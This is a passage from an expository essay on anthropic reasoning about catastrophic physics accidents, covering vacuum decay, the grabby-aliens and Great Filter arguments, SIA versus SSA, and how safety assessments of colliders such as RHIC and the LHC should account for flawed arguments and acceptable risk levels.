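An empty sky is evidence against accidents that spread slowly, but not against vacuum decay, which would spread at almost the speed of light and for which our only evidence is our own survival. In Olson and Ord's model, for each expanding civilization that should have reached us by now, (1 − v³)/v³ should be visible but still on their way, where v is their speed as a fraction of light speed. That ratio is seven at half the speed of light and falls to zero at light speed.

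Triggered and natural decay also have different long-term effects. Natural bubbles can start anywhere, so at a high enough rate they would eventually consume all of space, as Page assumes in *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009). Triggered bubbles start where civilizations live, near stars, which the expansion of the universe carries further apart. Tristan Cook estimates in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) that after about 200 billion years, regions not bound together by gravity will be permanently unable to reach one another. After that, even a bubble moving at light speed could not cross between them.

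In an appendix, Cook uses this model to estimate how much of space would eventually be consumed if civilizations triggered vacuum decay. The example assumes that life must pass five very difficult steps, each taking about 100 billion years on average, and that easier steps add half a billion years. Planets stay habitable for at most 5 billion years, and only one in 100,000 meets the other requirements for producing a civilization. The example also assumes that the early universe is almost uninhabitable. If one civilization in 1,000 then triggers vacuum decay soon after it appears, the resulting bubbles eventually consume about half of space.

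A rough calculation shows why such a small fraction is enough. A bubble that starts today could eventually reach about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. Allowing for overlap between bubbles, about 15 accidents per such volume would consume half of it, because 15 × 0.045 is close to ln 2, or 0.69. At one accident per 1,000 civilizations, this requires about 15,000 civilizations in a region with hundreds of billions of billions of planets.

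Cook calls the example "highly speculative", and its result follows from the chosen parameters, not from evidence that accidents occur. The example also describes the distant future, while our survival limits only accidents that could have reached us already. Cook adds that civilizations might use vacuum decay as a scorched-earth weapon when they meet. Cautious civilizations might therefore use some of their resources immediately instead of putting them all into expansion.

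### SIA favours rarer accidents

Kipping notes that in an infinite universe, our existence alone is little evidence about the spawn rate under SSA. SIA instead favours whichever spawn rate leaves the most observers like us. If infections and civilizations become more common together, the number of such observers first rises because there are more civilizations, then falls because too little space is left for new ones. It peaks when infections have affected 63% of the universe.

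That calculation keeps q fixed. To see what SIA implies about q itself, let N be the density of civilizations, meaning how many would arise in a given volume and time if nothing prevented them. Let c be the constant that turns this density into the expected number in our past light cone, so that Λ = cN. The number of civilizations like ours is proportional to N multiplied by the chance that no accident has reached them:

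N × e^(−cNq).

Differentiating the weight with respect to N gives (1 − cNq)e^(−cNq), which is zero when N = 1/(cq). For a given q, the weight is therefore greatest at the density where Λq = 1, and its value there is 1/(ecq). If accidents are ten times rarer, this density and the maximum weight are both ten times higher.

The next table compares two values of q, assuming that both are equally likely and that five values of Λ are also equally likely. Each entry is Λe^(−Λq), the weight under SIA.

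| Λ | q = 0.1 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 90 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 368 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.6 | 470 |

Under SIA, the probability that q is 0.1 falls from 50% to about 1%, mostly because of the extra weight for large populations. If we counted only the chance of surviving, e^(−Λq), the totals would be 1.3 and 3.3, and the probability would fall to 28%.

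Olson and Ord show more generally that if every order of magnitude for N is equally likely over a wide enough range, SIA divides the prior probability of each q by q and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The range has to include densities so low that Λ is far below 1 and so high that Λq is far above 1. If we were already sure that civilizations are extremely rare, e^(−cNq) would be close to 1 for every q, and SIA would not change our view of q.

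In Olson and Ord's paper, q is the chance that a civilization expands across the cosmos. A low q is bad news because it suggests that civilizations like ours tend to die out or stop short of expanding. If q is instead the chance that a civilization causes a spreading accident, the same calculation is reassuring, because a low q means that few civilizations cause one.

But the two results weaken each other. Suppose 10% of civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light and prevent new ones from arising in their path. Expansion and accidents both remove space for observers like us, so SIA's weight is proportional to 1/(0.1 + q), where q is the chance of an accident. Reducing q from 1% to 0.01% raises the weight by only about 10%, compared with a hundredfold without expansion. SIA is therefore strong evidence against spreading accidents only if fast expansion is also rare.

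Kipping also argues that SIA gives "tacit support" to the infection model. Without infections, SIA favours a crowded universe, but we see no other civilizations. Infections could be what keeps their number down, though Kipping concedes other explanations are possible.

Vacuum decay cannot explain why we don't see neighbours. If a bubble had destroyed a civilization before it emitted the light that would be reaching us today, the bubble would also have reached us by now. For any given N, an empty sky is equally likely with or without vacuum decay elsewhere, but fewer observers like us survive with it. SIA combined with the empty sky therefore still favours a lower q.

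### Why a deadline might explain our early arrival

SSA can support the opposite conclusion if many civilizations would otherwise arise long after us. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe.

Their argument uses a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Life must pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one that stays habitable for 5 billion.

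Hanson and colleagues estimate n by assuming that, on planets where life completes all the steps in time, each step and the time left over should on average be equally long. Earth will stay suitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, out of a total of about 5.4 billion. Solving 5.4/(n + 1) = 1.1 gives n ≈ 3.9. Using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear instead of the 1.1 billion gives n ≈ 12.5. They settle on 6 as a middle estimate for large regions of space, with a range of 3 to 12.

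About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If planets around such stars can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of all civilizations should arise as early as we did, unless low-mass stars are much less suitable than others. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be in roughly the first tenth of civilizations if life must pass six hard steps to produce one.

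Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly and prevent new ones from arising in the space they control. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, civilizations like ours can arise only before then, so our date is typical for such civilizations. The model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. We do not see them because they expand so fast that they are visible from few of the places they have not yet reached.

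Vacuum decay could set the same deadline. Hanson and colleagues mention that each grabby civilization might trigger it soon after appearing, an idea they credit to the physicist Adam Brown. Their model would still work with expansion at the speed of light. Cook concludes that SSA supports triggered vacuum decay as a deadline if some planets can stay habitable for 30 billion years or more.

A simplified calculation shows how later civilizations can reverse what SSA implies. Suppose that accidents have been starting at a steady rate since 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and ignore the expansion of the universe. The expected number of bubbles that have reached a given place then grows as the fourth power of the time since the first accidents. Suppose also that the universe is very large, that we arise at 13.5 billion years, and that our reference class is all civilizations. The table shows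 how likely our date is under SSA, relative to a universe without accidents. In the middle column, equal numbers of civilizations would arise at 9.5 and 13.5 billion years without accidents, and none would arise later. The last column adds a third group at 23.5 billion years, 98 times as large as either of the first two.

| Λq today | No later civilizations | Many later civilizations |
|---|---|---|
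| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

If no civilizations would arise after us, our date is evidence against accidents. The likelihood falls to one-twentieth when Λq is about 4, close to the original limit of 3. If most civilizations would otherwise arise after us, moderately frequent accidents make our date much more likely, because they prevent those later civilizations from existing. Very frequent accidents are still unlikely, because they would also have destroyed nearly everyone by our date.

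For a known Λ, SSA can therefore favour a larger q, but only up to the point where Λq is around 1. If Λ is 1,000,000, that means a q of about one in a million. SSA provides little information about how this product is divided between Λ and q, because doubling N and halving q leaves the share of civilizations that arise at our date unchanged. SIA also favours a Λq of 1 for each q, but it favours many civilizations with a low q over a few with a high q.

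### Is our early date evidence?

Cook could not reproduce the result that SSA favours grabby civilizations. Our date would also be typical if planets never stayed habitable for long, and SSA favours this explanation too. In one test, Cook started with a 0.3% chance that the longest-lived planets stay habitable for less than 10 billion years. Under SSA, this rose to 55%, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was 58%.

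When Cook instead assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years and gave the other parameters wide ranges, that probability was 59%. It fell to 40% when Cook counted only the evidence that we are not inside a grabby civilization's territory and left out the evidence that we see none. Long-lived planets therefore make a deadline more plausible under SSA, but not close to certain in these tests.

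Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. They compare us only with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, but with all civilizations when they conclude that we are early. We are not especially early compared with civilizations on such planets, because star formation will end and nearly all of those civilizations will arise within about 50 billion years. If the reference class is all civilizations and planets can be long-lived, the date when we arose favours few hard steps. Neither class alone supports the combination of many hard steps and long-lived planets that makes us look so early.

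The hard-steps model is disputed. Kipping cites a 2025 challenge by Mills and colleagues as a reason to leave hard steps out of a model of spreading infections.

In *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, Friederich and Wenmackers (2023) object to the inference even if the model is right. They adapt the philosopher Dennis Dieks's criticism of the doomsday argument, which has the same form as this inference.

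Their objection concerns what we are supposed to know before we learn our date. This background knowledge has to include enough cosmology, such as when stars form and how long planets stay habitable, for us to work out which dates are early. But it must not include our own date, because then our being early would already be certain under every hypothesis and could not favour any of them. No scientist has ever been in this position, since we learned about the history of the universe from a place and time we already knew.

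We therefore have no clear way to decide how probable a deadline would seem to someone with this strange background knowledge. If it would seem extremely improbable, our early date would not make it likely. A supporter of SSA could reply that we can imagine not knowing our date, just as Ana at first doesn't know her birth number. But Ana's example specifies the chances before she learns her number, and we have no such chances for grabby civilizations.

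Friederich and Wenmackers add that the argument can be reversed. If our background knowledge leaves open whether we belong to a grabby civilization, most observers in a universe full of such civilizations would live inside one, much later than us. Finding ourselves early and outside one would therefore be evidence against such a universe. This reversal does not work against vacuum decay, because nobody lives inside the bubbles.

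They also assign the grabby hypothesis a low prior probability because it requires civilizations to expand quickly, last almost indefinitely, visibly change the space they control and prevent others from arising there. Vacuum decay requires fewer assumptions about behaviour, since a bubble keeps expanding after its makers are dead and no one can arise inside it. But it does require that technology can trigger the decay, and our arrival date gives no independent reason to believe that.

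## Ask what can be learned about accidents that destroy only their makers

A civilization that destroys its own planet with a black hole does not affect Earth, and any local accident of ours is still to come. Let s be the chance that a civilization at our stage eventually destroys itself in a local accident. The probability that Earth would last 4.5 billion years and produce observers is the same whether s is 0.001 or 0.999, so the fact that it did gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two values of s. SIA does not change this, because the number of civilizations that reach our stage does not depend on what happens to them afterwards.

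Our own record with dangerous technology is short. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years without going extinct, which by the 3/N rule limits the annual risk of extinction to about 4%. This limit is weak, and it applies only to the machines we have built so far.

Evidence about s therefore has to come from other civilizations, and we have not seen any.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Robin Hanson (1998) treats that absence as evidence. Our past light cone contains about 10^21 stars, and apparently none of them produced a civilization that spread widely and visibly changed what it reached. Hanson lists nine steps on the way to such an expansion, including a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, complex cells, sex, tool-using animals and civilizations like ours. At least one must be very improbable. Hanson calls the combined obstacle the Great Filter and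 asks how much of it still lies ahead of us.

Let p be the chance that a star produces a civilization at our stage, and let q now be the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand. By the 3/N rule, the silence limits the product pq to about 3 × 10^−21. If p is one in a million, q is at most about 3 × 10^−15, but if p is below 3 × 10^−21, q can have any value. The easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects look, so Hanson would regard a signal from another civilization as bad news. Hanson adds that if much of the filter lies ahead, we should be especially careful about "world-destroying physics experiments".

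Hanson guesses that most of the filter is in the past. Eleven steps with an average chance of 1% each would be enough to make up the filter, since 0.01^11 is 10^−22. Ten of these steps are behind us, and the eleventh is to avoid destroying ourselves or permanently banning expansion.

A simplified example shows how much the silence alone should change our beliefs. Suppose civilizations are either common, with one for every 10^12 stars, or rare, with one for every 10^24. Suppose also that they are either durable, with an even chance of expanding, or short-lived, with a 1 in 10^12 chance of expanding. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%.

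| Civilizations are | Expanding civilizations expected among 10^21 stars | Chance of silence | Relative weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and durable | 0.0005 | Almost 1 | 1 |
| Rare and short-lived | 10^−15 | Almost 1 | 1 |
| Common and durable | 500 million | 0 | 0 |
| Common and short-lived | 0.001 | Almost 1 | 10^12 |

The silence rules out only the third row. The other three remain equally likely, so the probability that civilizations are short-lived rises from 50% to 67%. Someone who was already 90% confident that civilizations are rare would raise that probability only to 53%. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that we may well be alone, so the silence is weak evidence of danger ahead.

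### Why SIA places the filter ahead

The conclusion is completely different in the last column. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* (2010) points out that SIA favours hypotheses on which many civilizations reach our stage. If many reach it and none has visibly expanded, something must stop them later.

In the example, a universe with common, short-lived civilizations has 10^12 times as many people in our situation as one with rare, durable civilizations. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against the common, short-lived case would end at a million to one in its favour. If the two cases start out equally probable, our own chance of expanding falls from about 25% to less than two in a trillion.

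SIA leads to this result even though it cancels the ordinary doomsday argument. Grace explains why in *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*. The ordinary argument compares worlds that differ only in how many people come after us, as Ana's two worlds did. Hypotheses about the filter differ in how many people there are at our own stage, and SIA favours those with more.

In *SIA won't doom you* (2010), Stuart Armstrong objected that a universe can contain many civilizations at our stage without a late filter, because they might all have appeared too recently to have expanded. SIA would favour that universe too. Armstrong also described a set of four possible worlds in which SIA leaves the odds of an early filter unchanged. Grace replied that this set pairs large worlds that have early filters with small worlds that have late ones, and that SIA favours a late filter among worlds of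 equal size. Armstrong still thought that SIA probably increases the chance of doom, though only slightly.

A recent start is hard to reconcile with the age of other planets. Many Earth-like planets formed billions of years before ours, so if civilizations all arose at nearly the same time, something must have delayed them on every older planet. The size of the effect is more open to dispute, since it depends on the prior probability we give to civilizations being common.

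### What a search would tell us about survival

Olson and Ord also write q as a product of the chances of passing several independent challenges. They show that SIA shifts the estimate for each challenge the same way it shifts the estimate for q.

Suppose civilizations must avoid both fatal physics experiments and every other kind of disaster. For each challenge, the fraction of civilizations that succeed is either 1 or 1/100, with equal probability. SIA gives the lower fraction 100 times the weight, so the probability that it is the true one rises from 50% to 99% for both challenges. Our estimate of the risk from physics therefore increases, but only by as much as our estimate of the risk from other disasters, such as war and disease.

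This increase is limited, because there cannot be more civilizations than planets. If disease alone stopped so many civilizations that we would detect no others even if one arose on every suitable planet, SIA would give us no reason to favour a second obstacle.

In Olson and Ord's model, a thorough search that finds nobody has no effect on our estimate of q. Halving q and doubling the number of civilizations gives the same predicted number of visible expansions, and Olson and Ord start by assuming that every order of magnitude for the number of civilizations is equally likely. A null result therefore changes only our estimate of how common civilizations are.

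The search does change estimates of how fast civilizations can expand. SIA favours slow expansion because it leaves more room for observers like us. Someone who gave equal odds to a tenth and nine-tenths of light speed would become 99.9% confident in the lower speed, since expanding nine times as fast fills 729 times the volume in the same time. A perfect search that found nobody would restore the original 50%, because slow civilizations should be visible long before they arrive. Olson and Ord treat speed as a test of the whole approach. If very fast spacecraft prove practical, SIA will have made a bad prediction, and the pessimistic conclusion it supports about our survival will be less credible.

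Only a successful expansion would reverse the shift in q, because its likelihood is q, which cancels the division by q. By then the information would come too late to help us.

Finnveden (2019) used SIA to estimate how many expanding civilizations there are. SIA favours universes in which life arises easily, but the absence of visible civilizations limits how many can have expanded near us. Together, these imply that we should expect to meet others if our descendants travel far enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model reproduces this result. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1%. Under SSA, with all civilizations at our stage as the reference class, it is between 64% and 92%, depending on the prior. The model assumes that at least 1% of civilizations expand, so it can't show how far below 1% SIA would push that share.

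In the model, SIA no longer favors a low q if each expanding civilization runs a fixed, very large number of simulations of people at our stage, and these people count as observers in our situation. A lower q leaves room for more civilizations, but a smaller share of them run simulations. When we average over the unknown number of civilizations, the two effects cancel and each value of q keeps its prior probability. The argument for a late filter therefore assumes that few observers like us are simulated.

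### Universal doomsday

SSA can lead to a pessimistic conclusion even without using the silence as evidence. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) treat the share of civilizations that die early as unknown and ask what we can learn about it from our own early date.

In their model, a long-lived civilization eventually has R times as many people as a short-lived one, and f is the share of civilizations that are long-lived. Every civilization has the same number of people in its early period, when nobody knows which kind it is. The average population is 1 + f(R − 1) times that number. If we are a random draw from everyone who ever lives, the chance of being born in the early period is

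1/(1 + f(R − 1)).

With R equal to a million, this is about one in 500,000 if half of all civilizations are long-lived, but about one in two if only one in a million is. Our early date is therefore evidence that f is low. If every value of f was equally likely beforehand, the chance that our own civilization will be long-lived falls from 50% to about 1/ln R, or 7%. The ordinary doomsday argument would reduce it to one in a million.

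The result is worse when civilizations face several independent threats. The next table applies Gerig and colleagues' formula with R still at a million and, for each threat, all survival rates equally likely beforehand.

| Number of threats | Chance of long-term survival before the argument | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

These figures depend on spreading the probability evenly over survival rates, which suits physics accidents badly. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) distinguish particular dangers, which threaten one civilization, from universal dangers, which threaten all of them. An asteroid on course for Earth is a particular danger, while a process that fills most planetary systems with asteroids is universal. The argument raises the probability of universal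 dangers only. An easily triggered physics accident would be universal, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere and the experiment would therefore destroy either nearly every civilization that tried it or none.

With such an all-or-nothing danger, a small suspicion can dominate the result. Gerig and colleagues consider someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that only one civilization in a billion becomes large. If R is larger than a billion, the argument implies that this person should put the chance of long-term survival at no more than one in 1,000. A suspicion about disease with the same two numbers would have the same effect, so we cannot use the argument to decide which suspicion to investigate.

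The universal doomsday argument also depends on the choice of rule. SIA cancels it, and Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA. Under SSA, the argument disappears if the reference class contains only people at our stage, because all of them have early dates whatever f is. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* (2010), Grace argues that we should still raise our estimate of future filters, since SIA, full non-indexical conditioning and many versions of SSA all support this. SIA relies on the silence to reach that conclusion, while SSA relies on counting future people among those we might have been.

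### Other explanations of the silence

If q is the product of the chances of avoiding war, avoiding disease, avoiding a physics accident and wanting to expand, the silence limits only the product of all these chances and p. New explanations compatible with the silence keep appearing. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that falling populations end civilizations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that few civilizations ever build an industry in space that can extend itself.

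Hanson doubts that a lack of interest explains why civilizations don't expand. A few colonists from one civilization could start an expansion, so this explanation requires nearly every group in nearly every civilization to stay at home. For wars and social collapses to be the explanation, they would also have to stop civilizations very reliably.

A physics accident could be that reliable if the fatal experiment was attractive and gave no warning. But a local accident spares anyone living elsewhere, so it could explain the silence only if almost every civilization caused one before it had a self-sufficient settlement beyond its home planet. The accident would therefore have to be easy to cause with fairly early technology, which is where comparisons with cosmic rays are most likely to apply.

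Searches for other civilizations have not narrowed the possibilities much. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) counts more than 200 searches since 1960, none with a confirmed detection, and notes that they have covered a tiny fraction of the possible signals. One of the tighter radio limits, from *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025), is that at most one in 100,000 stellar systems within about 8,000 light-years has a very powerful transmitter that is on nearly all the time.

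This limit barely constrains how long civilizations last. Suppose a fraction a of stellar systems each produced one such transmitter at a random time in the past 10 billion years, and the transmitters operated for an average of L years. The share of systems with a transmitter operating now would be aL/10^10, so the search limits aL to 100,000 years. L could then be at most 100,000 years if every system produced a transmitter, but up to 100 million years if one in 1,000 did. Civilizations that never built such transmitters could have lasted any length of time.

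Searches of whole galaxies give more direct evidence about expansion. A civilization that used most of its galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes an earlier search of about three million galaxies that found none completely enclosed by structures that capture starlight. The 3/N rule gives an upper limit of about one such galaxy in a million. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) reaches a similar limit for moderately large galaxies whose artificial radio emission is comparable to a galaxy's whole energy output. The infrared limit applies only to very cold enclosures, and if a civilization used only a tenth of the starlight, its galaxy could be mistaken for an ordinary dusty one.

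These results strengthen the case that large expansions are rare. They do not tell us whether the missing civilizations died or never existed.

### What a destroyed planet would leave behind

Direct evidence of local accidents would be more useful, because the remains might identify the cause. A planet of Earth's mass that became a black hole would be less than two centimetres across, while one that became strange matter at about the density of an atomic nucleus would be roughly 300 metres across. Either would keep most of its mass and could go on orbiting its star.

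Astronomers could look for an object that pulls on its star like a planet but never blocks its light, though most ordinary planets also fit that description. Only about one in 200 planets with an orbit like Earth's passes in front of its star from our viewpoint, because the orbit has to be nearly edge-on to us. An Earth-mass object also moves a Sun-like star at only about nine centimetres per second, and activity on the star's surface can imitate larger movements. If the system's other planets did pass in front of the star, an object that didn't would be more suspicious, but a slight tilt of its orbit would explain it.

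Gravitational microlensing, in which an object's gravity briefly brightens a star behind it, can reveal dark bodies as light as Earth. It measures their mass but does not show whether they are rock, strange matter or black holes. Hanson cites a 1996 finding that the galaxy's outer halo contains relatively few dark objects with masses between Earth's and a tenth of the Sun's. Even a much stricter limit, such as one per cent of the halo's mass, would not help. For a halo of 10^12 solar masses, it would still allow about 3 × 10^15 Earth masses of dark objects, or some 30,000 destroyed planets for every star in the galaxy.

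Strangelet accidents might be easier to notice as they happened. Converting an Earth-sized planet would release roughly 3 × 10^39 joules, about 80 times as much energy as converting the Moon. If one per cent of that escaped as light, it would equal 2,400 years of the Sun's output. If the light was released within weeks, it would look roughly like a nova, a common eruption on a white dwarf. If astronomers watched 1,000 galaxies for ten years and could rule out such a flash in all of them, the 3/N rule would limit these accidents to three per galaxy every 10,000 years. That would still allow three million per galaxy over 10 billion years. A black hole might consume its planet without any comparable flash.

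A single remnant with a clear signature would be important evidence, although astronomers would have to rule out a natural black hole that the star had captured. Finding none would tell us much less. A sample of 1,000 Earth-like planets, all confirmed intact, would limit the destroyed share to 0.3%. In the example with common, short-lived civilizations, only one star in 10^12 would ever have had a civilization that destroyed its planet, so a galaxy like ours, with around 10^11 stars, would probably contain no remnants.

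## Apply the limits to new experiments, including those run by advanced AI

A laboratory planning a new experiment needs the probability that the experiment will cause a catastrophe, rather than the rate of natural catastrophes. It has to check whether nature has already produced the same conditions and, if so, compare the number of natural events with the number of planned trials. It also has to allow for the chance that its own argument is wrong.

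A future proton collider might have seven times the LHC's energy and make the same number of collisions. To match it, a cosmic ray hitting a proton would need 49 times as much energy as one that matches the LHC, because the available collision energy grows only with the square root of the cosmic ray's energy. Such cosmic rays are several thousand times rarer. If Earth has received 6 × 10^18 of them and the collider will make 2 × 10^17 collisions, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of one in 10 on the chance of disaster, compared with one in 50,000 for the LHC. Counting impacts on the Sun lowers the new collider's limit to about one in 100,000.

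For vacuum decay, the count can include every collision in our past light cone, which gives RHIC's limit of 6 × 10^−36. But even someone who accepts our survival as evidence should not believe the probability of disaster is that low.

### When the argument may be wrong

A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues add the other possibility:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

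The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the chance of disaster is 10^−12 if the argument is sound and 10^−6 if it is flawed, and that one such argument in 1,000 is flawed. Then

P(disaster) = (10^−12 × 0.999) + (10^−6 × 0.001) ≈ 10^−9.

This is a thousand times the figure in the safety report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Replacing 10^−12 with 10^−36 would lower the total by only 0.1%.

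Nobody has measured how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord's group looked at error rates in other fields. Medical journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Physicists may be more careful, but their error rate is probably not many orders of magnitude lower.

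A calculation with correct arithmetic can still give the wrong answer if the model or the underlying theory is wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory omitted radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered.

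Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. Ord's group counts about 30 steps in the supernova argument against strangelets. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, far larger than the argument's upper limit on the risk, 2 × 10^−9 a year. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which criticizes these calculations, itself misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two. Kent did not correct the error until 2015, after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried the figure.

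Philosophers still disagree about the rule behind the anthropic limits, which further weakens them. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that our survival tells us nothing about vacuum decay has to put the chance of a flaw at 10% or more. With the other figures unchanged, the total rises to 10^−7.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A mistake in an argument for safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous. For example, Jaffe and colleagues argued that the assumptions that would invalidate their limits based on the Moon and the stars would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

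Ord's group calculated how low the risk from the LHC would have to be to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the second term of the formula, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, could be at most 1.5 × 10^−7. If only one argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The group saw no good reason for such confidence and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word.

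That conclusion depends on treating 0.15% as a bold claim. Someone who thinks that disaster at the LHC would require several independent, unlikely facts about physics to be true could reasonably choose a far smaller number. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this is weak evidence about a risk of one in a million, because a risk that small would probably not have caused one anyway.

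Several arguments are safer than one if they fail for different reasons. Giddings and Mangano argued that small black holes evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and that neutral ones would have destroyed old white dwarfs. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. Their independence is doubtful, because unexpected behavior of gravity at short distances could affect all three. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the LHC dispute, adds that after the errors in earlier strangelet papers, we have to take seriously the possibility of an undiscovered error in Giddings and Mangano's paper too.

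Kent had proposed in 2000 that one team should argue for safety while another looked for flaws, and Ord's group recommends the same arrangement.

One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The group replies that, without a plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. Another objection is that the group's own argument might be flawed. Suppose a report gives a risk of 10^−9 and the formula raises it to 10^−6. Even with a 90% chance that the report was right, the combined estimate is about 10^−7, a hundred times the report's figure.

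### How small is small enough?

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. This is a rare case of someone naming an acceptable risk, though Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

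The RHIC assessments set no acceptable level of risk in advance, and Kent argues that they badly misinterpreted their own limits. Dar and colleagues derived a limit of 2 × 10^−8 on the probability of disaster over ten years of operation, and said this showed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, so the limit would allow one expected disaster, or a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven group described a limit of about one in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error".

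Kent suggests how that mistake might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, the Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions would imply about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon so far. The Moon's chance of surviving them would be e^(−10,000), which makes its survival look like proof of safety. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

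Kent converts the limits into expected deaths. With six billion people alive, a probability limit of 2 × 10^−8 allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the revised report's weakest limit, 10^−5, allows up to 60,000. Kent doubts that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Most theories of risk treat a small chance of a very large loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its expected value.

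Existing safety rules are stricter still. Britain's radiation authority required the risk from certain natural events at a nuclear waste site to stay below one in a million a year, even if such an event would typically kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an event that would kill everyone on Earth gives a maximum risk of about 10^−15 a year. Kent then includes future generations. If the population stays at ten billion for the next billion years and each person lives 100 years, the total is 10^17 lives, which lowers the maximum to about 10^−22 a year.

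Tegmark and Bostrom derived a limit of 10^−12 a year from Earth's formation date. That is a thousand times too weak for the first of these standards and ten billion times too weak for the second. The true risk may be zero, but the limit alone would not justify an experiment under either standard.

Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, rejected Kent's reasoning, calling it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. Another objection is that Kent ignores the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. Kent accepts that benefits could justify a risk, but then the laboratory would have to argue that the experiment was worth the risk, not that the risk was negligible.

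Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10^−9 a year. The limit of 10^−12 would pass easily. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not justify an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. The asteroid risk may also be avoidable, since people may be able to deflect asteroids.

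In its revised report, the Brookhaven group dropped its reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had approved RHIC partly based on the original version, and he knew of no effort to get it approved again.

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that the underlying problem is that government laboratories judge the risks of their own experiments. American law gives outsiders few ways to challenge these judgments, even though regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. By 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. Johnson thinks courts should be able to review such decisions.

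### When there are many programmes

A risk that is acceptable for one laboratory may be too high for a civilization with billions of them. Suppose each of 10^11 star systems runs its own accelerator programme, and we know only that each programme's risk of disaster is below 10^−12 a year. The expected number of disasters could then be as high as 0.1 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 99.3%.

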